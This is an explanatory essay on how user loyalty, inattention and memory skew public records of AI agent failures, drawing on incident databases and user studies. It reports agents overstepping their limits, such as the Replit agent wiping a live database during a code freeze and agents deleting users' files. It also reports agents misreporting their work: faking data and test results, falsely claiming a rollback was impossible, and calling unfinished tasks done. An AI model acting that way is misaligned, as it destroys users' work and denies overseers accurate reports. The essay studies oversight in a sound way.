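# How user loyalty to AI tools skews the public record of agent failures

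## The public record of agent failures and the users behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user by taking actions, such as editing files or sending email. Agents sometimes delete the wrong files, ignore an instruction, or report that they finished a job they never did. The companies that run agents may have logs of these failures, but everyone else relies on the public record: incident databases, news stories, forum and social media posts, published reports, and issue trackers (the pages where software users file bugs). Much of that record starts with a user deciding to report a failure. Users who are fond of a tool, have spent a lot on it, or have built a reputation around it might decide differently from users who don't much care about it. If so, the record depends on who uses a tool as well as on how often it fails.

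### What counts as a failure

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent. The project was under a code freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent nevertheless wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. According to *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI mishaps, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and fake test results. The agent also wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery.

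An agent failure is an event in which an agent acts against its user's instructions or reasonable expectations, or misstates what it did. The Replit agent did both. Lack of skill alone doesn't count. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used similar criteria in *Babysitting AI Agents* to sort Reddit posts about agents. They kept accounts of agents that exceeded the scope of a request, took consequential actions without approval or falsely reported an action as complete. They excluded general complaints, service outages and cases where the agent couldn't solve a coding problem. Because this approach measures failure against the user's expectations, the user is the first to judge whether an agent failed.

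Most official definitions of an incident are based on harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. It quotes the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, whose definition covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also counts near misses, events that could have done harm but didn't. If an agent edits a file it was told to leave alone and the user restores the file in ten seconds, the agent has failed but caused hardly any harm to record in a database.

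### Who feeds the record

The AI Incident Database relies on submissions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in it, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, or 84 percent, and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Most contributors submit an article they happened to read about an incident, and human editors then sort the material into discrete events. The database also accepts legal filings, academic articles and social media posts, but most of its material is news. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society. The contributors are therefore mainly people who read about AI failures, and only occasionally users whose own agents failed.

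The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses automation instead of volunteers. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. This makes it far bigger, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It is also messier, because articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, and some entries are trend pieces about AI risk rather than specific events.

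Both the database and the monitor include the Replit case. The database entry rests on five news articles, and its editors used the word "reportedly". The monitor's entry, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), has an AI-generated summary that states the story as fact. The press learned of the freeze and the agent's disobedience from Lemkin's own social media posts. Replit's chief executive apologised, so there is little reason to doubt that the deletion happened. But the five articles and two entries are not seven independent accounts, and if Lemkin had restored his data and said nothing, there might have been no entry.

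METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, holds 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. A grader model scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection). Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability tests, 21 from system cards, the documents that Anthropic publishes about its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR credits none to a user's post, so loyal users who keep quiet can't skew the catalogue much. Companies can, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The catalogue also covers only deliberate overreach, so an agent that deletes a folder because it got a path wrong would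 probably not qualify.

The remaining source, and the one closest to the events, is what users themselves post on Reddit, X, vendors' forums and the issue trackers of the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems that defied their users or hid what they were doing. They found 698 incidents, only a small fraction of which the AI Incident Database had captured. User posts are therefore a much richer source than the databases, at least for this kind of behaviour, but they also depend most on who feels like posting. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that people on Reddit may be more likely to write about unusual, frustrating or consequential experiences than routine ones.

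### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into an incident database as a funnel with six filters, which an event has to pass in order:

1. Detection: the harm happens and somebody could notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: a record of it comes into being and survives.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
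5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Agents' failures are hard to detect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an agent can take many steps without exposing a failure to the user, carrying the error into later actions. One of its examples is an A$440,000 Deloitte report containing fabricated research and quotes that were discovered only after publication. How soon anyone notices an error depends a good deal on how closely the user checks the work.

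Attribution is less clear, because the user often contributed to the failure. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Fortune (2026) traced the cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the real system as safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", but he still published the story. Another user with the same loss and the same diagnosis could fix the laptop, restore the data and report nothing, because they never thought of it as an agent failure.

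The public record of an agent failure is often a screenshot. When several developers complained in July 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data, eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* relied on images they had posted. In one, the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" on a live database. Users who close the window may lose that evidence. Fuller evidence, such as the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes while working), rarely gets into incident databases. Ezell and colleagues say this is because the databases are voluntary and the material may be sensitive.

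Private users have more control over disclosure than over any other filter. Nobody can make a hobbyist post about a lost folder, and the few legal duties to report failures fall on companies. Inside a firm, the decision may be the employer's.

Users have little control at the fifth filter, though the size of their audience still matters. The investor Matt Shumer posted on X that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. His post drew 4.5 million views, according to an article collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Four months earlier, a user in Australia had reported a similar loss in OpenAI's developer forum. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) describes how an agent running on GPT-5.4 emptied a project folder and deleted files from the desktop and other folders. The poster called it "another confirmed case" of a known issue. The AI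 Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page, which collects incidents that harmed the users of agents, lists Shumer's case but not the Australian one. It also doesn't list the case of Joey Kudish, a developer who lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol in the same week as Shumer or soon after and recovered them from backups. The database may list either case under another heading, and two absences are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern Mengesha and colleagues describe, in which dramatic harm to a vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking person is most likely to be included.

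Editors, or the language model used in their place, decide what to include and how to divide it into entries. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for the loss of Shumer's files and of another developer's database, whereas the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers reports from multiple developers in one entry.

The user strongly influences the first four filters and has very little influence on the last two. The reporting probability of a failure is the chance that it ends up as a report in a given channel. For a forum post, this is the product of the chances of detection, attribution, recording and disclosure, each given that the earlier steps have occurred. A database entry needs two more factors, for capture and scope. Because the factors multiply, small differences between users compound quickly. Suppose, with invented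 figures, that failures encountered by loyal users pass each of the first four filters 80 percent as often as those encountered by indifferent users. They would then become public only about 41 percent as often (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41), even if nobody did anything that looked like a cover-up.

A vendor's public figures can have the same problem. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI tools, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. This is the number of reports, which may differ from the number of deletions.

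### Loyalty and the other reasons for silence

Loyalty is a user's disposition to stay with a tool and favour it. It has at least three sources, which can occur separately. Attachment is an emotional bond with the tool or the character it presents. An attached user might give the agent a name and miss its old manner after an update. Sunk cost is money, time or effort that the user has spent and cannot recover. It should not affect later judgement but often does, as when someone who has spent three months fitting their work around one agent finds reasons to think well of it. Identity investment is the degree to which using or recommending a tool is part of how people see or present themselves. A consultant who gives talks on running a business with one particular agent has a strong identity investment in it, but may feel no affection for it.

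All three could work through rationalization, which means reinterpreting a failure so that it no longer counts against the tool or the choice to use it ("my prompt was vague"). This would mostly act at the attribution filter, and the user would sincerely believe there was nothing to report. A loyal user could also recognize the failure and keep quiet to protect the tool. Consumer researchers call it a buffering effect when a strong relationship with a brand softens the reaction to its failure, and an amplifying effect when it intensifies the reaction. With an amplifying effect, an angry loyal user might report more than anyone else. Loyal users probably also have more exposure, meaning more use in which a failure could occur, so they could file more reports in total while reporting a smaller share of the failures they see.

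Users may stay silent about agent failures for reasons other than loyalty, and any claim about loyalty has to account for them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that developers inside companies may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts because of confidentiality, and that less technical users may not recognise the behaviour as noteworthy. Employers also have reputations to protect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) expects this to keep agent failures out of public view in future, as it has so far, and finds no collection of the subtler failures that organisations discover internally. Some users don't know where to report. According to Wei and Heim, not every model developer gives users a channel for reporting harm, and the forms that exist don't always capture what happened. Many people surely lack the time to report, particularly when they have to repair the damage,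 for example by rebuilding a database.

Users may also keep quiet about agent failures for fear of looking incompetent, which is easy to confuse with loyalty. In September 2026 a Reddit user described how a Claude Code agent, asked to repair isolated copies of some software, had followed links out of the copies into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Nobody has independently verified the account. Fadilpašić (2026) reported it for the technology site TechRadar in *'I broke something'*, under a summary line saying that Reddit agreed it was "a classic case of FAFO", which is slang for bringing trouble on yourself. Anyone reading that thread with a similar story had a good reason to keep it to themselves, though the thread doesn't show that anyone did.

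These reasons for not reporting can be told apart in principle, since they should respond to different changes. Anonymous reporting should help embarrassed users but have little effect on those who don't believe the tool was at fault. A one-click form helps busy users. Neither change frees an employee from a confidentiality agreement. Embarrassment should make users about as quiet about a tool they dislike as about one they love, whereas loyalty should make them quieter about the one they love.

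### What nobody has measured

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured both loyalty to an AI agent and the reporting of its failures in the same people. The link is a hypothesis, and the support for it comes from related subjects such as chatbots, brands, medicines and cars.

The closest evidence comes from interviews in *A Life of Its Own* (2026) with people who keep agentic AI companions, which offer a relationship and can also act on a computer. One participant's agent modified files on her machine and disrupted its own messaging connection, so she cut its permissions to read-only. Another felt hurt when her agent forgot things about her. She knew these were engineering problems but still told the interviewers that "he himself isn't like that", and she and the agent worked out design changes together. A third was content to leave some bugs unresolved because they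 didn't "really affect the relationship". All three dealt with the problems privately. If attachment does keep failures out of the public record, this is how it would happen. But the interviews don't measure reporting, and people with no attachment to their software also fix it without telling anyone.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that among interviewees who felt AI had made them more capable, even consequential errors did not significantly change how they used it. A chatbot had nearly embarrassed one small-business owner in front of investors, but she still credited AI with raising her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80. Her loyalty may be rational. The finding is also about chatbots and continued use, and people can keep using a product while complaining about it loudly.

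The large collections of posts can't settle the question either, because they contain people who reported failures, and the people who matter most are those who saw a failure and didn't report it. To find them, a researcher needs a source of information about failures other than the user. The obvious candidate is telemetry, the data a system automatically records about its own operation, most of which the developers hold. A researcher could then directly test whether loyalty affects reporting by combining telemetry with a questionnaire on users' attachment, spending and identity, and a record of which failures each user reported.

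## What users notice and remember

Users can report only the failures they noticed and still remember. Many failures go unreported because users missed or forgot them, and most of these would go unreported even if nobody had any feelings about their tools. A missing report is therefore not enough to show loyalty, since the public record looks the same whether a user never saw a failure or saw it and kept quiet.

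Mittal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They compared what people post about agents, what experienced users remember when asked, and what those users recognise when they read an example.

### What people post

The researchers collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read some by hand, had a language model look for types of failure they had missed, and ended up with 23 types. They then used a language model to classify the posts and found that 4,367 of them, about 2.7 percent, described at least one failure. Some described several, for a total of 6,623 failures.

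The most common complaint was about an agent that kept running without getting anywhere (15.4 percent of the failures). The next most common complaints were about agents that broke an explicit instruction (13.0 percent), departed from the expected plan (11.5 percent) or gave a false account of what they had done (10.3 percent). An agent bypassed a security control in only 1.3 percent of the failures. Over time, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from about 31 to 21 percent of the total, while complaints about stalled, wasteful or prematurely ended work grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. The researchers suggest that people may have started handing over bigger tasks as agents got better at following instructions.

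The 2.7 percent is a share of all posts, many of which are tips, news or opinions, so it isn't a failure rate. It is also probably too low. In a test on 95 posts, the classifier's labels were right about 95 percent of the time, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures that human readers had marked. The classifier had already flagged most of those posts, so it may well have missed a larger share of the failures in the full collection.

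### What people remember

In July and August 2026 the same team surveyed 73 people who used agents often, 45 percent of them software engineers. Each participant first described an occasion when an agent hadn't met their expectations. Psychologists call this unaided recall. Each then read short scenarios, based on real Reddit posts, for five of the 23 types, and chose whether each type had happened to them, hadn't happened but was plausible, or was implausible. This is cued recall, because the scenario prompts the memory.

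Only 36 of the 73 users described a specific event that counted as an agent failure. The others gave vague or general accounts, even though they were heavy users paid to think about this subject. The unaided answers covered 14 of the 23 types of failure. After reading the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each type. The starkest example was an agent that flatters or apologises too much. Nobody had mentioned this unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it.

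Participants may have noticed and remembered more than the 14 types they reported, because the survey asked for only one occasion. Even 36 accounts spread evenly at random over 23 types would cover only about 18 of them. Participants may also have remembered the flattery but chosen something they thought more worth telling. Whether they forgot it or left it out makes little difference to the public record, because people are unlikely to post on Reddit about a failure that seems too dull to mention in a paid survey.

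*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey about generative AI in general, found that scenarios led participants to consider a wider range of failures, but many kinds still came up rarely or not at all.

Mittal and colleagues also checked whether the types people recalled or posted about most were the ones that most people had experienced. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. They ranked the 23 types from most to least common on each measure. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a type's two positions and n is the number of types. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0.

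Users' reported experience of agent failures had almost no correlation with either unaided recall (−0.060) or Reddit frequency (0.031). Two randomly shuffled lists would look much the same, with each failure type's two positions nearly eight places apart on average. On this evidence, a ranking of agent failures based on Reddit posts is a poor guide to which failures users run into.

Those two numbers are limited evidence. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type. If 8 out of 16 have experienced a failure, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters, and this kind of noise pushes a correlation towards zero. With just 23 types, a true correlation of around 0.4 in either direction would also be compatible with the results. In addition, the survey counts people who have ever met a failure, so someone who meets it every week counts once, whereas the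 Reddit figures count every mention. The study therefore gives no support for using Reddit to estimate how often failures happen, but it doesn't prove that posts and experience are unrelated.

Published research reflects what people experience no better. Mittal and colleagues rated how developed the research on each type of failure was, based on signs such as benchmarks, surveys and workshops. It was somewhat less developed for the failures that more people had experienced (a correlation of −0.46). Eleven of 17 raters had seen an agent keep running without making progress, but the search found only three papers on the subject. One of 14 had experienced an information leak, which has an established research field. The researchers think leaks deserve that attention because they can do so much harm, but someone who relied on the literature would misjudge which failures are common.

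### The failures nobody sees

Participants also rated each type of failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.61, a fairly strong tendency for more serious failures to be rated harder to notice. Bypassing a security control, for example, scored 4.24 for severity and was among the types that people expected to have trouble noticing. An agent misstating which tools it has scored 1.83 for severity.

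These are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, and people may partly have reasoned backwards, judging a failure to be serious because they thought they would miss it. Still, even in the cued answers, more people said they had experienced the types of failure that were easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46). Five of 17 said an agent had bypassed a security control while working for them, and some of the other 12 may have had the same experience without finding out.

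*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether users notice defects in an agent's code. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, had a defect that made the built-in checks fail on others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks on the rest. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

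The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and spotted four more but failed to repair them. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often the wrong kind. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases across the tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result.

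Success rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall rate of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. But people who missed a defect and felt sure of their work knew of no failure to report, however they felt about the agent.

Logs of real sessions don't necessarily fill this gap. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. They counted an episode only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the conversation. In 22.6 percent of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by calling an unfinished task done. Because this figure includes only false reports that developers caught and challenged, the study can't measure how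 many others they believed.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whether or not the user objected. The model judged that something had gone wrong in 63 percent of them, and that in 79 percent of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many users simply left, and some of them surely did so because they noticed the answer was bad. The share with no sign fell to 50 percent in conversations where the user wrote more than once. These were all chats, so the failures don't include harmful actions by agents, such as deleting files. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same prompts, but the sample contained only single-message conversations, so it shows little about how often people now object.

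### Why experienced users are more forgiving

One result in Mittal and colleagues' survey looks like an effect of loyalty. In 187 of the 365 ratings, the participant had personally experienced the failure, and in another 114 they hadn't but thought it plausible. Those who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than those who only thought it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. They also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice. The statistical model adjusted for failure type, so these differences don't arise just because common failures tend to be mild.

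Mittal and colleagues remark that two participants gave severity ratings that don't reflect the work they described. One discarded all the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, then called the failure "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The other left an over-engineered change unused and introduced time limits and approval steps, yet called the failure "not at all serious". Rationalization would produce this pattern, since people who want to keep thinking well of their agent, or who have sunk a lot of time into it, might well play down the trouble it caused.

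But the participant who redid the fix had also learned to write down the limits of each task and look through the changes themselves instead of trusting the agent's summary. A failure really is less serious for someone who knows how to catch and undo it. The rest of the survey fits this reading. People who had experienced a failure more often proposed practical remedies, such as better instructions or checking by hand, while those who only imagined it were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. The researchers think familiar remedies help explain the milder ratings.

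They also point to the description–experience gap, a finding from research on risky choices that people give more weight to a risk when they read about it than when they know it from experience. Someone reading a scenario about deleted files thinks of the worst case, but someone who has had files deleted three times may mostly remember that the backup worked, even if they have no fondness for the tool.

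The survey also missed people who had given up on agents. The researchers deliberately recruited frequent users, who rated their use of agents at 4.73 out of 5 on average, so anyone who lost a month's work in 2025 and stopped using agents would not have qualified. People who have experienced a failure and still use agents every day are disproportionately those whose failures were bearable, so their ratings would be milder even if nobody had changed their mind. Similarly, if the worst instances of each type of failure are the hardest to notice, the ones users know about would be the milder ones.

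Each participant answered only once, so the survey can't separate these explanations. There is more evidence for learned remedies and selection than for rationalization. Participants described remedies in their answers, and selection follows from how they were recruited, but nobody measured how attached or committed they were. To test rationalization, a researcher would need ratings from the same people before and after a failure, to see whether those with the most at stake softened their ratings the most. Whatever the explanation, the people who use agents most seem to treat many failures as routine. They probably post about them less for that reason, but the survey didn't ask about posting.

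### How trust reduces checking

Engineers and psychologists studied a similar problem in aircraft, called automation complacency, long before coding agents existed. It occurs when a person who is supposed to monitor an automated system checks it less than they should and misses failures as a result. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. People whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. But according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Users of agents are usually in that situation, because people delegate to an agent largely so that they can do something else.

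Users may notice a smaller share of an agent's failures as the agent becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring how prone people are to complacency, cites findings that operators detect more failures when a system is less reliable, and that people who trust a system more tend to monitor it less effectively. If an agent failed half as often and its users caught half as large a share of the failures, they would notice only a quarter as many as before, and the number of reports would make the improvement look larger than it was.

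Checking less can still be the right decision. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and an unnoticed failure wastes an hour. If the agent fails on one task in five, skipping the check loses twelve minutes per task on average, so the user should check. If it fails on one in twenty, skipping loses three minutes, so checking isn't worth the time. (These figures are invented and assume that a check always works.) A user who stops checking for this reason trusts the agent because it has performed well, but will still miss failures, as a devoted fan would.

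Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a regular AI user who said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment, vigilance seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. Skill clearly helped, since beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

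Outside the laboratory, people often approve agents' actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so people who are careful about code aren't necessarily careful about actions. Only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did.

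Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The reason is unclear. Knowledgeable users may feel they can tell which requests are harmless, and some may have learned of problems because they let their agents do more.

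Larger numbers come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests but rejected 39 percent of its plans. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, and partway through each session the vendor replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, which it published to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't risking their own files. Even so, the drop within a session is hard to explain by anything except fatigue or habit.

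*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it, for example because it showed a short command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. Some of the people who turned off approval requests had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session.

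### Loyalty or earned trust

None of these studies isolates the effect of loyalty. Anthropic's testers come closest to a group without it, because they were paid to work in someone else's test environment and had little reason to protect the product. They still let most of the dangerous commands through, so a large amount of inattention can occur without loyalty, and any effect of loyalty would add to that.

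The best data on how checking changes with experience are ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the company's coding agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. The rise could reflect growing attachment, trust that the agent had earned, or just people changing a default setting they found annoying. But interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of the agent's turns among new users to around 9 percent among experienced ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed, and blind devotion is unlikely to explain it. Interviews and surveys don't clearly separate the causes either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' oversight varied with risk, the importance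 of the task, trust and time pressure, and repeated approval could reflect fatigue instead of a real preference.

Wu and colleagues' survey doesn't rule out some effect of loyalty. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1 percent. The differences between developers could include affection for a tool or pride in using it, but they could equally be differences in skill, tolerance for risk, or employers' deadlines.

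Users whose trust is earned and users who are loyal should behave differently when an agent's performance changes. A user whose trust rests on results should check more after the agent gets worse, and should treat an equally reliable rival much the same once they know its record. A loyal user would go on checking their favourite too little and be stricter with the rival. A researcher could test this by giving people identical work with identical defects, labelled as either their favoured agent's or a competitor's. Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks would suit this test because the researchers planted the defects and could count every one that a participant missed.

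## Identity: defending a tool and turning against it

A user who notices a failure still has to decide whether to blame the agent, and identifying with the tool could influence that decision. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on coffee shops, clothing and phones. It shows that when a brand people identify with fails, they sometimes defend it and sometimes turn against it.

### Why people defend a brand that failed

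Self-brand connection is marketing researchers' term for how much people have made a brand part of their self-image. The marketing professor Tiffany Barnett White explained in The Daily Illini's *University researcher explores how connection to brand affects self esteem* (2011) that it differs from liking a brand or using it often. A developer might use a coding agent ten hours a day because an employer pays for it and feel no such connection.

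In theory, people who identify with a brand experience its failure as their own, and they repair their self-image by rationalizing the failure as minor, atypical or someone else's fault. If this is right, bad news about the brand should lower their self-esteem but do little to change their opinion of the brand. They should also stop defending it once they have another way to feel good about themselves.

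White tested this with Shirley Cheng and Lan Nguyen Chaplin in two experiments, published in 2012. One involved 30 women and the other 170 undergraduates, according to Boing Boing's *Fanbois treat criticism of favorite brands as threat to self-image* (2011). The researchers measured participants' self-esteem before and after showing them negative information about their favourite brand. For example, people who identified with Adidas learned that its Olympic sponsorship had been a marketing flop. The Daily Illini reported that participants with a strong connection to the brand had meaningfully lower self-esteem afterwards and were more likely to agree with statements such as "I'm not the person I want to be". Self-esteem hardly changed among those with a weak connection.

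The strongly connected participants nevertheless kept their good opinion of the brand, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Research: Brand-conscious consumers take bad news to heart*. White added that people who can affirm themselves in other ways are "not defensive at all". The drop in self-esteem suggests that fans did not simply disbelieve the news, since they would then have had little reason to feel worse.

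In four studies reported in *When a Threat to the Brand Is a Threat to the Self*, Lisjak, Lee and Gardner (2012) measured how strongly American students identified with Starbucks or Facebook, gave them an editorial criticising the company, and recorded how their opinion of it changed. Students who identified with the brand responded to a threat to it as they did to a threat to themselves. But those who defended the brand had low implicit self-esteem, and they did so when the researchers had made them focus on themselves. Implicit self-esteem is how positively people react to themselves without thinking about it, and it is measured indirectly. According to *Love Thyself, Love Thy Brand*, Van Camp's summary for public relations professionals, some of these students thought better of Starbucks after reading the criticism than before.

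The researchers then gave students at Northwestern University another source of pride by asking them to rate the students and professors at their own university and at another one on qualities such as intelligence and likelihood of success. Students with low self-esteem who had rated their own university more highly no longer defended Starbucks.

This is the best evidence for the theory because it counts against the obvious alternative, earned trust. Earned trust could explain why one critical editorial wouldn't much change the minds of people who identify with a brand, since they may simply know a lot of good things about it. But it doesn't explain why praising their own university would make a difference, because that gives them no information about a coffee company. It also doesn't explain why anyone would like a company more after reading criticism of it.

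The effect may be small outside these studies. Yu, in *Cultural Influences on Brand Identification and Brand Defense*, a student thesis supervised by Gardner, extended the work to iPhones and Nike clothing. In Yu's first study, 502 people from the United States and East Asia read made-up blog posts criticising the two brands, then marked how their opinion had changed on a scale from −8 to 8. The average change was +0.50 for the iPhone and +0.12 for Nike. Yu had predicted a stronger defence of the phone because people carry their phones every day and adapt them to their tastes. Many users also adapt agents to their tastes, with standing instructions, notes and custom commands.

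These shifts are small on a 17-point scale, though. On average, American participants became slightly less favourable (−0.59), while East Asian participants became more favourable (+1.21). The averages include people with little connection to either brand, so they don't contradict the earlier studies, but they give no reason to expect most users to defend a product.

All of these participants read about a failure rather than experiencing one themselves. Khamitov and Grégoire (2019) point out that marketing researchers have studied negative events in three largely separate fields (service failures, brand transgressions and product-harm crises), with different theories and methods. A user whose files have vanished resembles the customers in research on service failure, while the people reading that user's post resemble the students who read about Starbucks. The experiments may therefore be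 a better guide to how fans treat other people's reports than to whether they file their own.

If so, identity could affect the record through replies that discourage further reports. A user who posts about a deleted folder and gets twenty answers blaming the prompt may not post again. Some AI communities do resist outside criticism. *My Boyfriend is AI*, a 2025 analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI companions, found advocacy and resistance to such criticism in 15.43 percent of the discussions it covered. But nobody seems to have measured how many agent failures go unreported because of replies that blame the user.

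Most of the brand studies also measure how much people like a brand, not whether they report its failures. A developer may write a careful bug report because they think the agent is the best on the market.

### Why loyal users might complain more

The economist Albert Hirschman made a general argument of this kind in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation or product gets worse, people can leave, for example by buying from a competitor, or they can try to change things by complaining to the management or protesting in public. Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. Loyal customers don't want to leave, so loyalty should make exit less likely and complaints more likely, especially if customers think that complaining works. Someone who has already switched to a rival agent has little reason to document the faults of the old one.

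This argument seems to fit coding agents well. There are several good ones, and a user with no attachment to any of them can often switch in an afternoon without telling anyone why. Public complaints would then come disproportionately from people who care about the tool and want the vendor to fix it, whereas the experiments on brand defence suggest the opposite skew.

Hirschman recognised that some loyal members don't notice a decline or won't admit it to themselves, so they neither leave nor complain. Loyal users may also complain privately. If a fan sends a careful account of a failure to the vendor's support address, the vendor learns about it, but the public record doesn't change.

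Some customers complain out of anger instead of a wish to help. *Double jeopardy*, a study of people who complain about companies online, contrasts two effects that Yany Grégoire and colleagues had identified in customers with strong bonds to a company. The bond can soften a customer's reaction ("love is blind") or feed a desire for revenge ("love becomes hate"). In the second case, the customer may become even more aggressive after the company tries to make amends.

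The angry reaction has a lot to do with betrayal, which *Recover from a Service Failure* distinguishes from disappointment. Customers feel betrayed when a brand breaks a norm they consider fundamental to the relationship, such as honesty. A late parcel is disappointing. If the company also insists it arrived on time, a customer who has trusted the company for ten years may well feel betrayed, while a first-time buyer probably just wants a refund.

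Studies of online complainants, like collections of posts about agents, leave out everyone who kept quiet. They can only show that customers with close ties to a company are angrier or more persistent once they start complaining. To learn whether loyalty makes people speak up, researchers need to start with people who have all experienced the same failure.

### When buffering gives way to amplifying

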